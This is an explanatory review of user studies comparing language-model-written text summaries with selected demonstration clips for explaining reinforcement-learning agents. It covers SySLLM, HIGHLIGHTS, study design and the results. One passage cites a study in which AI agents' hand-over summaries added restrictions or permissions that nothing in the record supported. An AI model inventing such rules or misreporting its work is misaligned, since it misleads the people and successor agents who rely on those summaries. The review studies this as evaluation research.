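# Text or demonstrations: user studies of how people come to understand AI agents

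## Agents, policies and how understanding is tested

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller. Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell how the agent will behave from the numbers inside it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain agents' behaviour to the developers who debug them and the people who work with them. They can convey an agent's overall behaviour by describing it in words or by showing selected clips of the agent at work. Experimenters have compared descriptions and clips by asking people which they prefer and by testing what people can do afterwards.

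### An agent, a key and a door

In the Unlock task, an agent in a small room of square cells has to fetch a key from the floor and open a locked door in the wall. Unlock belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for testing agents. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) lists the seven actions in MiniGrid: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, open and "done". Some actions have no effect in certain situations, such as trying to pick something up when nothing is in front of the agent.

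The state is the situation at a given step, including where the key lies, which way the agent faces and whether it carries the key. The agent often observes only part of the state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines it as a rule that may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting layout until the door opens or time runs out. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, so a clip of the agent shows part of a trajectory.

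Reward is the number the agent receives after each action, and training pushes the policy towards a high total over the episode. In MiniGrid the agent usually gets its reward only at the end. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for several of the tasks as r = 1 − 0.9 × t / T, where t is the number of steps the agent took and T is the step limit. If T is 70, opening the door on step 20 earns 0.74, opening it on step 44 earns 0.43, and failing earns nothing. Picking up the key also earns nothing, so the agent has to learn that this detour leads to a reward later.

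A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose that on step 20 the agent stands in front of the door holding the key, and that its policy is to open the door at the next chance. Opening it now has a Q-value of 0.74. Walking into the closed door wastes a step, so its Q-value is 0.73. Turning away wastes two steps, because the agent must turn back, so its Q-value is 0.72. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards a little, which this example ignores.) The gap between the best and worst actions is small here, so a mistake barely reduces the expected reward. The gap would be wide beside a pool of lava, where one wrong step ends the episode. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this gap to pick the moments of an agent's behaviour most worth showing to people.

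Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, built three versions of the key-and-door agent and measured each over 500 episodes.

| Agent | How it acts | Mean reward | Mean episode length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Heads for the door in few steps, with a wide view of the room ahead | 0.73 | 20.25 steps | 93% |
| Short-sighted | Has the same aim, but views only a 3 × 3 patch of cells | 0.41 | 44.43 steps | 77% |
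| Random | Picks any action with equal probability | 0.00 | 70.00 steps | 0% |

The random agent's 70 steps are the time limit, but the other rows are harder to interpret. The short-sighted agent takes more than twice as long as the goal-directed one and fails more often, but a reader can't tell from its scores what it does with the extra steps.

### One decision or the whole policy

Suppose the short-sighted agent turns left on its seventh step and someone asks why. "Because there is a wall in front of it" would explain that one decision, and is usually called a local explanation. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs a global explanation, which describes how it behaves in general. A policy summary is a short global explanation, given in words or as selected clips.

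Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explanations of single actions convey the immediate context of a choice but not the plan behind it, while explanations of the whole policy must omit detail to stay readable. Someone could read a hundred correct explanations of the short-sighted agent's single actions and still not notice that it follows the right-hand wall.

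Saulières counted 176 works that explain the whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. Most of the 176 put the policy itself into a readable form, such as a decision tree, so only some of them are policy summaries.

A text summary is a policy summary in ordinary language. Admoni and colleagues introduced SySLLM, a method in which a language model writes the summary from captioned records of the agent's behaviour. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues later published the method under the title *From Actions to Words*. According to its summary, the goal-directed agent "demonstrates a pattern of turning towards the nearest key or door once identified". The short-sighted agent's summary describes a right-wall method, in which the agent moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. The random agent's summary mentions that the agent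 picks up keys and drops them without using them.

A demonstration summary presents the same behavior through clips of the agent acting. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as conveying an agent's strengths and weaknesses by showing what it does in a few informative states. For their comparison, Admoni and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also selects for variety, to choose 20 moments from 300 recorded episodes. A viewer of the short-sighted agent's clips sees it run along a wall, turn and run along the next one, and has to decide for herself whether it follows walls. A reader of the text is told that it does and has to trust that this is right.

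### What people say and what they get right

Subjective measures record what people report about an explanation, usually on a Likert scale, a set of numbered options running, for instance, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Admoni and colleagues used a seven-point scale to ask about eight qualities, including clarity, completeness and usefulness. They also asked participants which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour and how strongly they preferred it, with 4 out of 7 meaning no preference. In a third kind of self-report, people state how confident they are in an answer they have just given.

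Objective measures record what people get right or wrong when they use an explanation. A result means little unless it is compared with each measure's chance level, the score expected from guessing.

In policy identification, people match a summary to the agent it describes. Admoni and colleagues showed each participant a summary and three videos of about 20 seconds, each showing a different agent, so random guessing would be correct one time in three.

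In goal identification, people choose from a list the goal that researchers trained the agent to pursue. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes the method. Researchers write N different reward functions for one environment and train a separate policy on each. They then show people an explanation of one policy and ask which goal the policy was trained for, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in N. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and four goals, so guessing would score 25%. The goals are eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly.

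In action prediction, people say what the agent will do next. Formally, they receive an explanation of policy π in state s and try to name π(s), the action the policy selects there. Guessing at random among MiniGrid's seven actions would be right about 14% of the time, but a simple strategy can score much higher. If an agent moves forward in half its steps, always answering "forward" would be right 50% of the time. This is one reason Gyevnar and Towers advise researchers to include a condition with no explanation.

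Luck also has a large effect on scores in short tests. Towers and colleagues asked each participant four goal questions for each type of explanation. Someone who guessed every answer would get at least three right about 5% of the time, so one person's score is weak evidence, and the averages over all 100 participants are much stronger. Admoni and colleagues asked three identification questions and paid a £1 bonus for a perfect score, which someone guessing would win about once in 27 tries.

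Milani and colleagues argue that researchers must test whether an explanation is useful as well as ask whether people believe it is, since people can overestimate or underestimate its usefulness. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with a new form of summary and 3.1 with an older, flowchart-like one, yet their ratings showed only a limited preference for the new form. The researchers suspect that this was because people found flowcharts familiar.

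Researchers use the terms "subjective" and "objective" in different ways. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) classify people's predictions of an agent's actions as "subjective" because the data come from people. They reserve "objective" for quantities that need no human participants, such as the agent's total reward. Most researchers who run the experiments instead use the terms to distinguish participants' opinions from their correct answers, which is more useful for comparing text with demonstrations.

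### Who sees what, and in what order

In a within-subject design, each participant sees every condition, while in a between-subject design each sees only one. Suppose 100 people are to compare a text summary with a set of clips. If all 100 see both, the experimenter can subtract each person's rating of one from their rating of the other, which removes the effect of some people giving higher ratings overall. But what they see first affects how they judge what they see second. If 50 people see the text and the other 50 see the clips, nothing carries over, but the two groups may differ by chance and the experimenter needs more people to detect the same effect.

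The standard remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, in which half the participants see the text first and half see the clips first, so any advantage of going first applies equally to both. With more conditions, experimenters often randomise the order, as Towers and colleagues did with their four types of explanation.

Admoni and colleagues used both designs in one study. Their preference task was within-subject, with the order reversed for half the participants. Their identification task was between-subject. This makes sense because anyone who has just read that an agent follows the right-hand wall will look for wall-following in the clips. The separation was imperfect, however, because the same people had done the preference task first, so every participant had already seen both the text and the clips for one of the agents in the identification task.

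Experimenters also need to know that participants understood the task and were paying attention. A comprehension check tests whether participants understood the instructions. Admoni and colleagues made people pass a quiz on the rules of the key-and-door room, and Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both opening questions wrong. An attention check comes later and catches people who have stopped reading, typically with a question that any careful reader would answer correctly. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after excluding those who failed the attention question or finished in less time than the videos lasted. Towers and colleagues had no attention checks and wrote that they would add them if they ran the survey again.

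The choice of participants also matters. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a careful within-subject comparison of chart summaries with animated ones, with attention checks and a count of correct answers as well as ratings. But its 116 participants came from university mailing lists, and 107 were under 35.

### How rare user studies are

Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning report no user study. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 count by Milani's group, in which only 16 of 74 papers included one. The group's earlier version, from 2022, had 12 of 49. In the newest count, Saulières, whose selection of papers runs up to 2024, found user studies in 55 of 238. All three shares lie between 21% and 25%. The surveyors chose their papers in different ways and the samples overlap, so these counts are poor evidence about a trend, but they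 give no sign of rapid improvement.

The figure for explainable AI as a whole looks far lower. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts it at 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. It used a keyword search that found only 253 papers mentioning human studies or similar terms, and would have missed studies that went by other names. The gap therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning researchers are thirty times more likely to test their explanations with people.

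Even the figure of 55 studies overstates the evidence on text and demonstrations. Many experimenters collect only opinions, and Gyevnar and Towers complain that studies with human participants commonly favour self-reports. A comparison also needs a second method, but Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers (not necessarily the same 55) compared their explanations with those of another method in the field.

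Because there are so few experiments, researchers disagree about how to explain a policy. Advocates of text say a written summary spares people the work of finding the pattern in an agent's behaviour, and they can cite the SySLLM study, in which most participants preferred the written summary. Advocates of demonstrations reply that clips show what the agent actually did, without relying on a language model that could misdescribe it. Others, including Gyevnar and Towers, would judge any explanation by what people can do with it.

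## The case for text summaries

Admoni and colleagues have made the fullest case for text. They complain that clips and most other explanations of a policy leave people "to reconstruct intent, adaptability, and failure modes from fragmented evidence". A text summary directly states a pattern in an agent's behavior, for instance that it opens the red door before the blue one.

Proponents also argue that text summaries can cover more of an agent's behavior. People won't watch hundreds of episodes, so their idea of the agent depends heavily on which few clips they see. A language model can summarize what recurs across the records of 50 episodes.

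Text can also give reasons. A clip may show an agent turning into an empty corner, and a sentence can add that the agent could not see far enough to know the corner was empty. This ability to explain is the most attractive part of the case for text and the hardest to support, because a language model that reads records of behaviour has no access to the neural network that produced the behaviour. Admoni and colleagues warn that a language model may write fluent, plausible descriptions that don't match the policy, and they designed SySLLM with that risk in mind.

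### How SySLLM writes a summary

SySLLM first uses hand-written rules to caption each step of an episode. One set of rules describes what the agent can see, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and another names the action it takes, such as "move forward". The language model works only from these captions, so its summary cannot include anything they omit. Someone also has to write new rules for each environment, which is easy for a simulated grid and much harder for a robot with a camera.

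The captions go into a "textual experience buffer", a log with one entry per step. Each entry holds the episode number, the step number, the two captions and the reward so far. For the key-and-door agents, the log covers 50 episodes, or about 1,000 entries for the goal-directed agent and 3,500 for the random one, based on their average episode lengths.

SySLLM then places the log in a prompt, which Admoni and colleagues printed in full in an early version of their paper. The prompt includes the agent's goal, the available actions, the 70-step limit and a note that the walls are fixed. The language model's task is to describe recurring patterns, analyse the agent's decisions, and report step counts and success rates, in language that non-technical people can follow. It also has to work out the agent's field of vision, "considering it may not see the entire grid but only a part of it".

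When a log is too long for the model to process at once, SySLLM splits it into pieces that fit, has the model summarise each piece, and then has it summarise the summaries. It repeats these steps if the result is still too long. Admoni and colleagues needed this for Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which a single episode can exceed the model's limit.

A language model writes something different each time, so SySLLM generates ten candidate summaries and keeps one. It passes each candidate through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(Tᵢ) is the list for candidate i, the average of the ten is

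c = (φ(T₁) + φ(T₂) + … + φ(T₁₀)) / 10,

and candidate i lies at a distance dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖ from that average. SySLLM ranks the candidates by distance and keeps the fifth closest. Admoni and colleagues explain that candidates near the average tend to make general statements while those far from it dwell on particular situations, so they chose one in the middle. This procedure compares the candidates only with one another and never with the log. If all ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one will contain it too.

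### A summary of the goal-directed agent

The early version of the paper includes one complete summary, of the agent that has a wide view of the room and heads for the door. Much of it is right. It describes how the agent finds the key, picks it up and then "shifts its focus to finding and reaching the corresponding door". It also gives the length of successful episodes as about 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured average of 20.25.

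The summary also describes "70 episodes", but the log held 50. The 70 may come from the 70-step limit in the prompt. The summary gives no success rate, although the prompt included a request for one and the agent fails in about 7% of episodes.

The most serious problem is that the summaries' sentences about vision do not show which agent has the wider view, the main difference that the researchers built into the two agents. The summary of the agent with the wider view infers "a limited perception range" and recommends a wider field of vision. The other agent's summary contains almost the same sentence, that the immediate field of vision heavily influences the agent's decisions. Neither sentence is strictly false, since neither agent can see behind itself. The prompt had suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid, which probably explains why both summaries mention it.

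### What the experts accepted

To measure accuracy more systematically, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents. For each agent, three of the students watched a video of about 120 seconds and each wrote a summary, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split every summary into individual claims about the agent's behaviour.

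Recall measures how much of the experts' summaries also appears in SySLLM's summary. Each expert point scores 1 if SySLLM's summary contains the same point, 0.5 if it contains a partly overlapping one and 0 otherwise. Precision measures how much of SySLLM's summary the experts accept. Each expert also judged, on the same scale, the SySLLM points missing from their own summary. Across eight agents, six in MiniGrid and two in Crafter, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839.

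These are good scores, though the paper overstates them in calling them "consistently above 0.8". Four of the eight agents fell below 0.8 on one or both measures. The goal-directed agent had the lowest recall, 0.687, and its summary covered half of one expert's points but 92% of another's. The paper reports the experts' agreement as 70%, or 0.72 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. That correction should lower the figure, so either one number is wrong or the coefficient counted near-misses as partial agreement.

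One claim was rejected by every expert who judged it. In the Crossing task, where an agent has to get past walls to reach a green square, SySLLM wrote that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". None of MiniGrid's actions checks for a wall, so any checking would happen inside the agent's network, where neither the experts nor the language model could observe it. Admoni and colleagues count this as a rare case of SySLLM making something up.

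The scores are hard to interpret because the researchers had no baseline. A language model that had never seen the lava agent could guess that it avoids lava, so without scores for summaries written from the task description alone, nobody can say how much of the 0.84 came from reading the log. The experts had also watched only two minutes of video, so they may have rejected true claims about things they didn't see and accepted plausible claims they couldn't check.

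The paper also uses performance figures as support, citing the goal-directed agent's 93% success rate for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent could succeed that often in other ways. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which extracts rules from a textual explanation and checks whether they are correct. Such a test could count how often the short-sighted agent turns when it meets a wall.

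All of SySLLM's summaries came from gpt-4-turbo, an old model due to shut down in 2026 according to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but nobody has repeated the expert check with one. The nearest recent evidence is about agents that summarise their unfinished work so that a successor can continue it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2–2.4% of these summaries contained a restriction with no basis in the record, and 0.1–1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These rates are low, but they cover only two kinds of error, and the AI readers who confirmed the errors saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged.

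Summarising many records may be harder than summarising one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined AI systems that search for documents and write reports from them. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for extracts from single documents and 62.0% for summaries of all the documents a query returned. However, combining web pages is a different task from describing an agent, and SySLLM's results show no similar drop in quality. Its two Crafter summaries, which required splitting long logs, scored above average on both recall and precision.

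### Why three in four people preferred the text

The preference task used the goal-directed and short-sighted agents, and each of the 192 participants judged summaries of one of them. Participants first watched a 120-second video of that agent completing full episodes. Then they rated the text summary and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, one after the other, on the eight scales. Finally, they chose which of the two they preferred, rated how strongly they preferred it and gave their reasons.

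Text scored higher on all eight scales. The average difference across the scales was about one standard deviation of the differences between individuals (t = 13.99), a large effect for a study of this kind. When asked to choose, 145 of 192 participants (75.5%) preferred the text.

The mean comparative rating was 5.97 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Admoni and colleagues compare this with the neutral 4 and conclude that people substantially preferred text. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 75.5% who chose text. If the scale ran from a strong preference for clips at 1 to a strong preference for text at 7, the 47 people who chose the clips would presumably have answered 3 or less. Even if everyone else had answered 7, the mean could not have exceeded 6.02, and a mean of 5.97 would have required a standard deviation of at least 1.69, above the reported 1.44. More likely,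 people rated how strongly they preferred the summary they had chosen. In that case, the mean of 5.97 reflects strong preferences overall, including those of some people who preferred the clips.

Participants gave much the same reasons as the advocates. One wrote that interpreting the clips "is based on my view which is subjective", while the information in the text was objective. Another had seen the agent turn at odd corners and was pleased that "the summary explains why". A third liked learning about "the maze strategy to always turn right when it hits a wall", which viewers with no coding background might have missed.

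Some of the participants' reasons for preferring text should worry its advocates. The participant who called the text objective was reading one language model's interpretation, chosen from ten. The one who liked the maze strategy thought the summary had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", but the agent is a small neural network and contains no line of code about turning right. Another reason for preferring the text was that it describes information "that isn't visible in the video", which readers have no way to check.

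The study also cannot show whether people preferred the text summary for its medium or its content, because it differed from the video summary in both. The text drew on 50 episodes, included step counts and came from a model that knew the task's goal and rules. The clips came from a larger pool of episodes but showed only 20 short moments, with no commentary. People may have preferred having the pattern pointed out to them, and a narrated video might have pleased them just as much. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same information, for instance by comparing the clips with a text that describes only those 20 moments.

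The opening video put the clips at a further disadvantage. Participants had already watched the agent for two minutes before they saw the clips, so more footage could add little, whereas the text gave them something new. Two of the eight scales measured this directly. Participants judged whether the summary provided insights "not immediately apparent from watching the demonstration video alone" and whether they would rather have the summary than just watch the video. The result is therefore good evidence that people who have watched an agent want a written account of it. A manager who has never seen the agent might choose differently. Preference is also subjective, and when the same participants later had to match summaries to agents, those with text did not do significantly better.

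### When "why" is a guess

The participants who valued reasons were relying on the language model to identify them correctly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. The researchers programmed the agents' strategies, so they knew the real reasons for the agents' behavior. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, some explored every room first, and others walked a fixed route, ignoring the rubble and victims.

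GPT-4 had to explain single actions using a decision path (a short chain of rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent), samples of the agent's recorded states and actions, or only the task description and the current situation. The hardest cases were moments when a rescuing agent and an exploring agent would have made the same move. An expert checked by hand how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy.

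| What GPT-4 received | Rescues at once, ambiguous moments | Explores first, ambiguous moments | Walks a fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 by default explained the actions of an agent in a rescue task as attempts to rescue people. Its explanations seemed perceptive when the agent was doing that, but were almost always wrong when it wasn't. Each figure for the ambiguous moments is based on only 20 explanations, but a fall from 60% or 70% to zero is too large to attribute to chance. The result is also relevant to SySLLM's missing baseline, because a model with no record of the agent's behaviour could still name a conventional agent's strategy most of the time.

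SySLLM gives its model far more evidence, with 50 whole episodes in which a habit such as exploring first would show up repeatedly. It correctly identified the random agent as having no strategy, so its model does not always treat agents as competent. The risk is greatest for an agent that mostly behaves as expected but departs from the obvious strategy in a way that few episodes reveal, which is also the kind of agent developers most need to be warned about.

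Readers may not notice when an explanation is invented. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 university students to mark false information and faulty reasoning in explanations. The students' marks showed no significant relation to the actual errors, though the study was too small to rule out a considerable ability to spot them. The students also did not significantly prefer explanations based on decision paths to those based on recorded states and actions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but said they liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), a forerunner of this study, also found that invented content made no significant difference to people's preferences.

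The students' predictions give stronger support for text. They saw an animation of an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations based on decision paths, the odds of a correct answer were at least four times as high as with no explanation, and the students did about as well as with explanations written by a human expert. Text based on recorded states and actions did significantly worse. So a written explanation can improve people's predictions, provided its connection to the agent's behaviour rests on more than the language model's built-in assumptions. However, each explanation covered a single action, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the explanations with clips.

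### Telling people what a robot has not learned

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compared explaining in words with having people watch the robot, using a real robot arm. Twelve participants taught the arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table by guiding it by hand. They knew the four requirements: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from both the laptop and people. The robot's earlier training had left one of these unclear, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would give better corrections if they were told which one was unclear.

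Every participant worked under three conditions, in a balanced order. In one they received no guidance, in another they watched the robot carry the mug the way it had learned so far, and in the third they heard a sentence naming the requirement the robot was uncertain about. The researchers then retrained the robot on each person's corrections and measured how much its choice of path improved, as a share of the range between the worst and best paths available. Its choice improved by 0.021 when participants had heard the sentence, but got worse by 0.016 when they had watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had received no guidance.

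The explanation helped mainly because the learning algorithm took into account what participants had been told to focus on. When participants had heard which requirement was unclear, the algorithm assumed they had concentrated on it and gave their corrections extra weight on that requirement. It did not do this in the other conditions. Without the extra weight, the corrections that followed an explanation made the robot worse by 0.017, similar to the corrections in the other conditions. When the algorithm applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

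After hearing the explanation, participants overwhelmingly reported that they had concentrated on the right requirement, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. This supports the advocates' complaint that viewers have to diagnose the problem themselves and can get it wrong. But the test was narrow, because participants watched a single movement instead of a chosen set of clips, and the explanation was one sentence that named a single gap instead of describing a policy and was always correct by design.

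Unlike the SySLLM participants, these participants showed no overall preference for text. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete movement to correct. Ratings of mental and physical effort did not differ significantly either, though with 12 people the study could have detected only a large difference.

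Even a correct sentence caused some confusion. When participants were told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some moved the arm as far away as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the words with a picture of the intended behaviour.

Admoni and colleagues have a similar plan for policy summaries. The summary would include clips of the agent displaying each pattern that the language model describes, so that readers could compare the claim with what the agent did. They hope this would also reduce invented claims, but they have not yet tested the plan. If the system looked only for clips that fit the claim, it could probably find some even for a habit that the agent shows one time in ten. Readers would also need to see moments when the agent did something else,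 and to know how common they were.

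## The case for demonstrations

Admoni and colleagues want clips mainly so that readers can check the text against them, whereas advocates of demonstrations would start with the clips. A clip records the states an agent reached and the actions it took, so nobody has to translate its behaviour into words. It also makes no claims about motives, so it can't include a false one like the claim, generated by SySLLM, that an agent checks for walls. Viewers may still invent a motive themselves.

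Amir and Amir presented HIGHLIGHTS as an alternative to unedited footage and to explanations of single decisions, not as a rival to text. Most footage is dull, such as an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and people may stop paying attention before anything important happens. They compare a good summary to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to assess players, but add that those videos tend to show only successes, whereas a summary of an agent should include its failures.

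The weakness of demonstrations is that their usefulness depends on which clips are chosen. A summary that showed a self-driving car only on an empty motorway would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would not show how the car reacts when someone steps into the road. Most research on demonstrations is therefore about which clips to show.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state an importance score, the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

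I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent has three actions in a corridor, with Q-values of 10, 9.5 and 9. That state's importance is 10 − 9 = 1, since the agent can expect about the same reward whatever it does. Beside a pool of lava, the Q-values are 10, 9 and −50, so the importance is 10 − (−50) = 60. If the summary has room for one clip, HIGHLIGHTS shows the agent beside the lava.

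The program runs the agent through a number of simulations, 50 in the original study, and scores the importance of each state as the agent reaches it. It keeps a list of the five most important states, replacing the lowest-scoring one when a new state scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so each clip lasts 40 steps and ends ten steps after the important state. After adding a state, the program waits 50 steps before considering another, so the clips don't overlap.

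The Q-values come from the agent, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. An agent that had never learned to avoid lava might give the three actions beside the pool values of 10, 9 and 8. The importance would fall from 60 to 2, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave the clip out, although it shows what the agent's owner needs to know.

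The formula also depends heavily on the worst action, even if no agent would ever consider it. Some later papers, including *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022), subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The state beside the lava then scores only 10 − 9 = 1, because the agent has two good options. A state with values of 10, 4 and 4 scores 6 under either formula, so it ranks below the lava state under the original and above it under the newer version. Viewers who want to know whether an agent is safe may need to see both the moments when some mistake would be disastrous, which the original formula finds, and the moments when only one action is good, which the newer one finds.

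HIGHLIGHTS can also fill a summary with near-copies of the same scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this problem by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replacing that state if the new one is more important. Suppose a summary of a Ms. Pac-Man agent contains an escape from a ghost, with an importance of 60, and a dash for an energy pill, with an importance of 20. The agent then makes a similar escape, with an importance of 50. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the dash with the new escape, because 50 is more than 20. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape only with the old one and leave the summary unchanged, because 50 is less than 60.

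### The original experiments

Amir and Amir tested both methods on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which they had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched video summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents whenever they picked the better player. The videos did not show the score.

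In the first experiment, 40 people each made nine choices, one for each pair of agents with each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%.) The advantage over random clips was significant for only one pair, the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents.

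The opening clips were genuine, but they were most misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to compare, the weakest agent and the strongest. They steered people towards the weakest. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, and one participant predicted that this agent's "risky turns" would end its game first.

The second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips. Both HIGHLIGHTS methods beat random clips, with odds ratios of 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.1 for HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's variety rule made a significant difference only for the hardest pair, the 200-episode and 400-episode agents, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen the weaker agent get eaten.

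That explanation also shows that a single clip can matter a lot. Only the random summaries varied between participants, so the result for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV comes from one set of five clips for each agent. Recruiting more viewers would give a better estimate of how people respond to those clips, but wouldn't show whether the method usually finds clips that good.

Participants also had a poor sense of when a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents without making them more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary don't know what it has left out. Participants tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the other clips, but the preference was significant only for the strongest agent.

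These experiments show that well-chosen clips are better than carelessly chosen ones. The experiments did not compare clips with text, and in the SySLLM study most people preferred text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

### Showing where two agents differ

Summarizing agents separately is an awkward way to compare them. Two good agents may rank the same states as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir proposed showing people the moments when the agents choose different actions.

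Their program lets one agent, the leader, play while it asks the other what it would do in each state. When the answers differ, the program lets the second agent follow its own choice for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the leader's path. It repeats the process with the roles reversed. To rank the disagreements, it compares the places the two agents reached:

importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|

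The value of a state, V, is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good it is, after the program puts both estimates on the same scale. If one agent would overtake a car on the left and the other on the right, this may count as a disagreement, but it scores near zero if both agents end up in equally good positions.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. Of 74 participants, some saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries and the rest saw summaries of the agents' disagreements, and all had to pick the better player in each pair of agents. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. Several people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed the frog hopping back and forth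 between logs.

A second experiment, with 45 people, gave weaker results. Participants compared driving agents that the researchers had rewarded for different habits, such as keeping their distance from other cars or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and said which agent showed more of a given trait. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers for one pair of agents, mainly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping agent showed it in the right-hand lane. Disagreements did somewhat worse on a question about another pair, though not significantly, because the clips showed an agent rewarded for driving in a clear lane speeding down an empty one, which made it look less careful than it was.

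Participants had no clear preference between the two methods, and their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly in either experiment. Participants who saw disagreements in Frogger made much better choices, but apparently without noticing that their summary was better.

Both methods need a fixed list of actions to compare. Many robots don't have one because, for example, a wheel can turn by any angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) instead proposes choosing clips by how far two agents' behaviour diverges.

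### Has the agent got better or worse?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) applied the same idea to two versions of one agent. People who correct an agent tend to assume it has improved, but retraining can make it worse. The researchers wanted to know which clips would help people notice when it does.

The agent moved around a MiniGrid room collecting coloured balls. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants watched it play, corrected any moves they disagreed with and received an updated agent, which the system chose from a small set of ready-made policies to fit their corrections. They did this five times. The analysis covers 280 people in four groups:

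- 69 learned only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the update.
- 62 saw the old and new versions side by side in the room where they had given their corrections.
- 76 saw both versions in a randomly chosen room.
- 73 saw both versions in the room where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept or reject each update. The researchers judged their choices by the two versions' average scores across 18 rooms.

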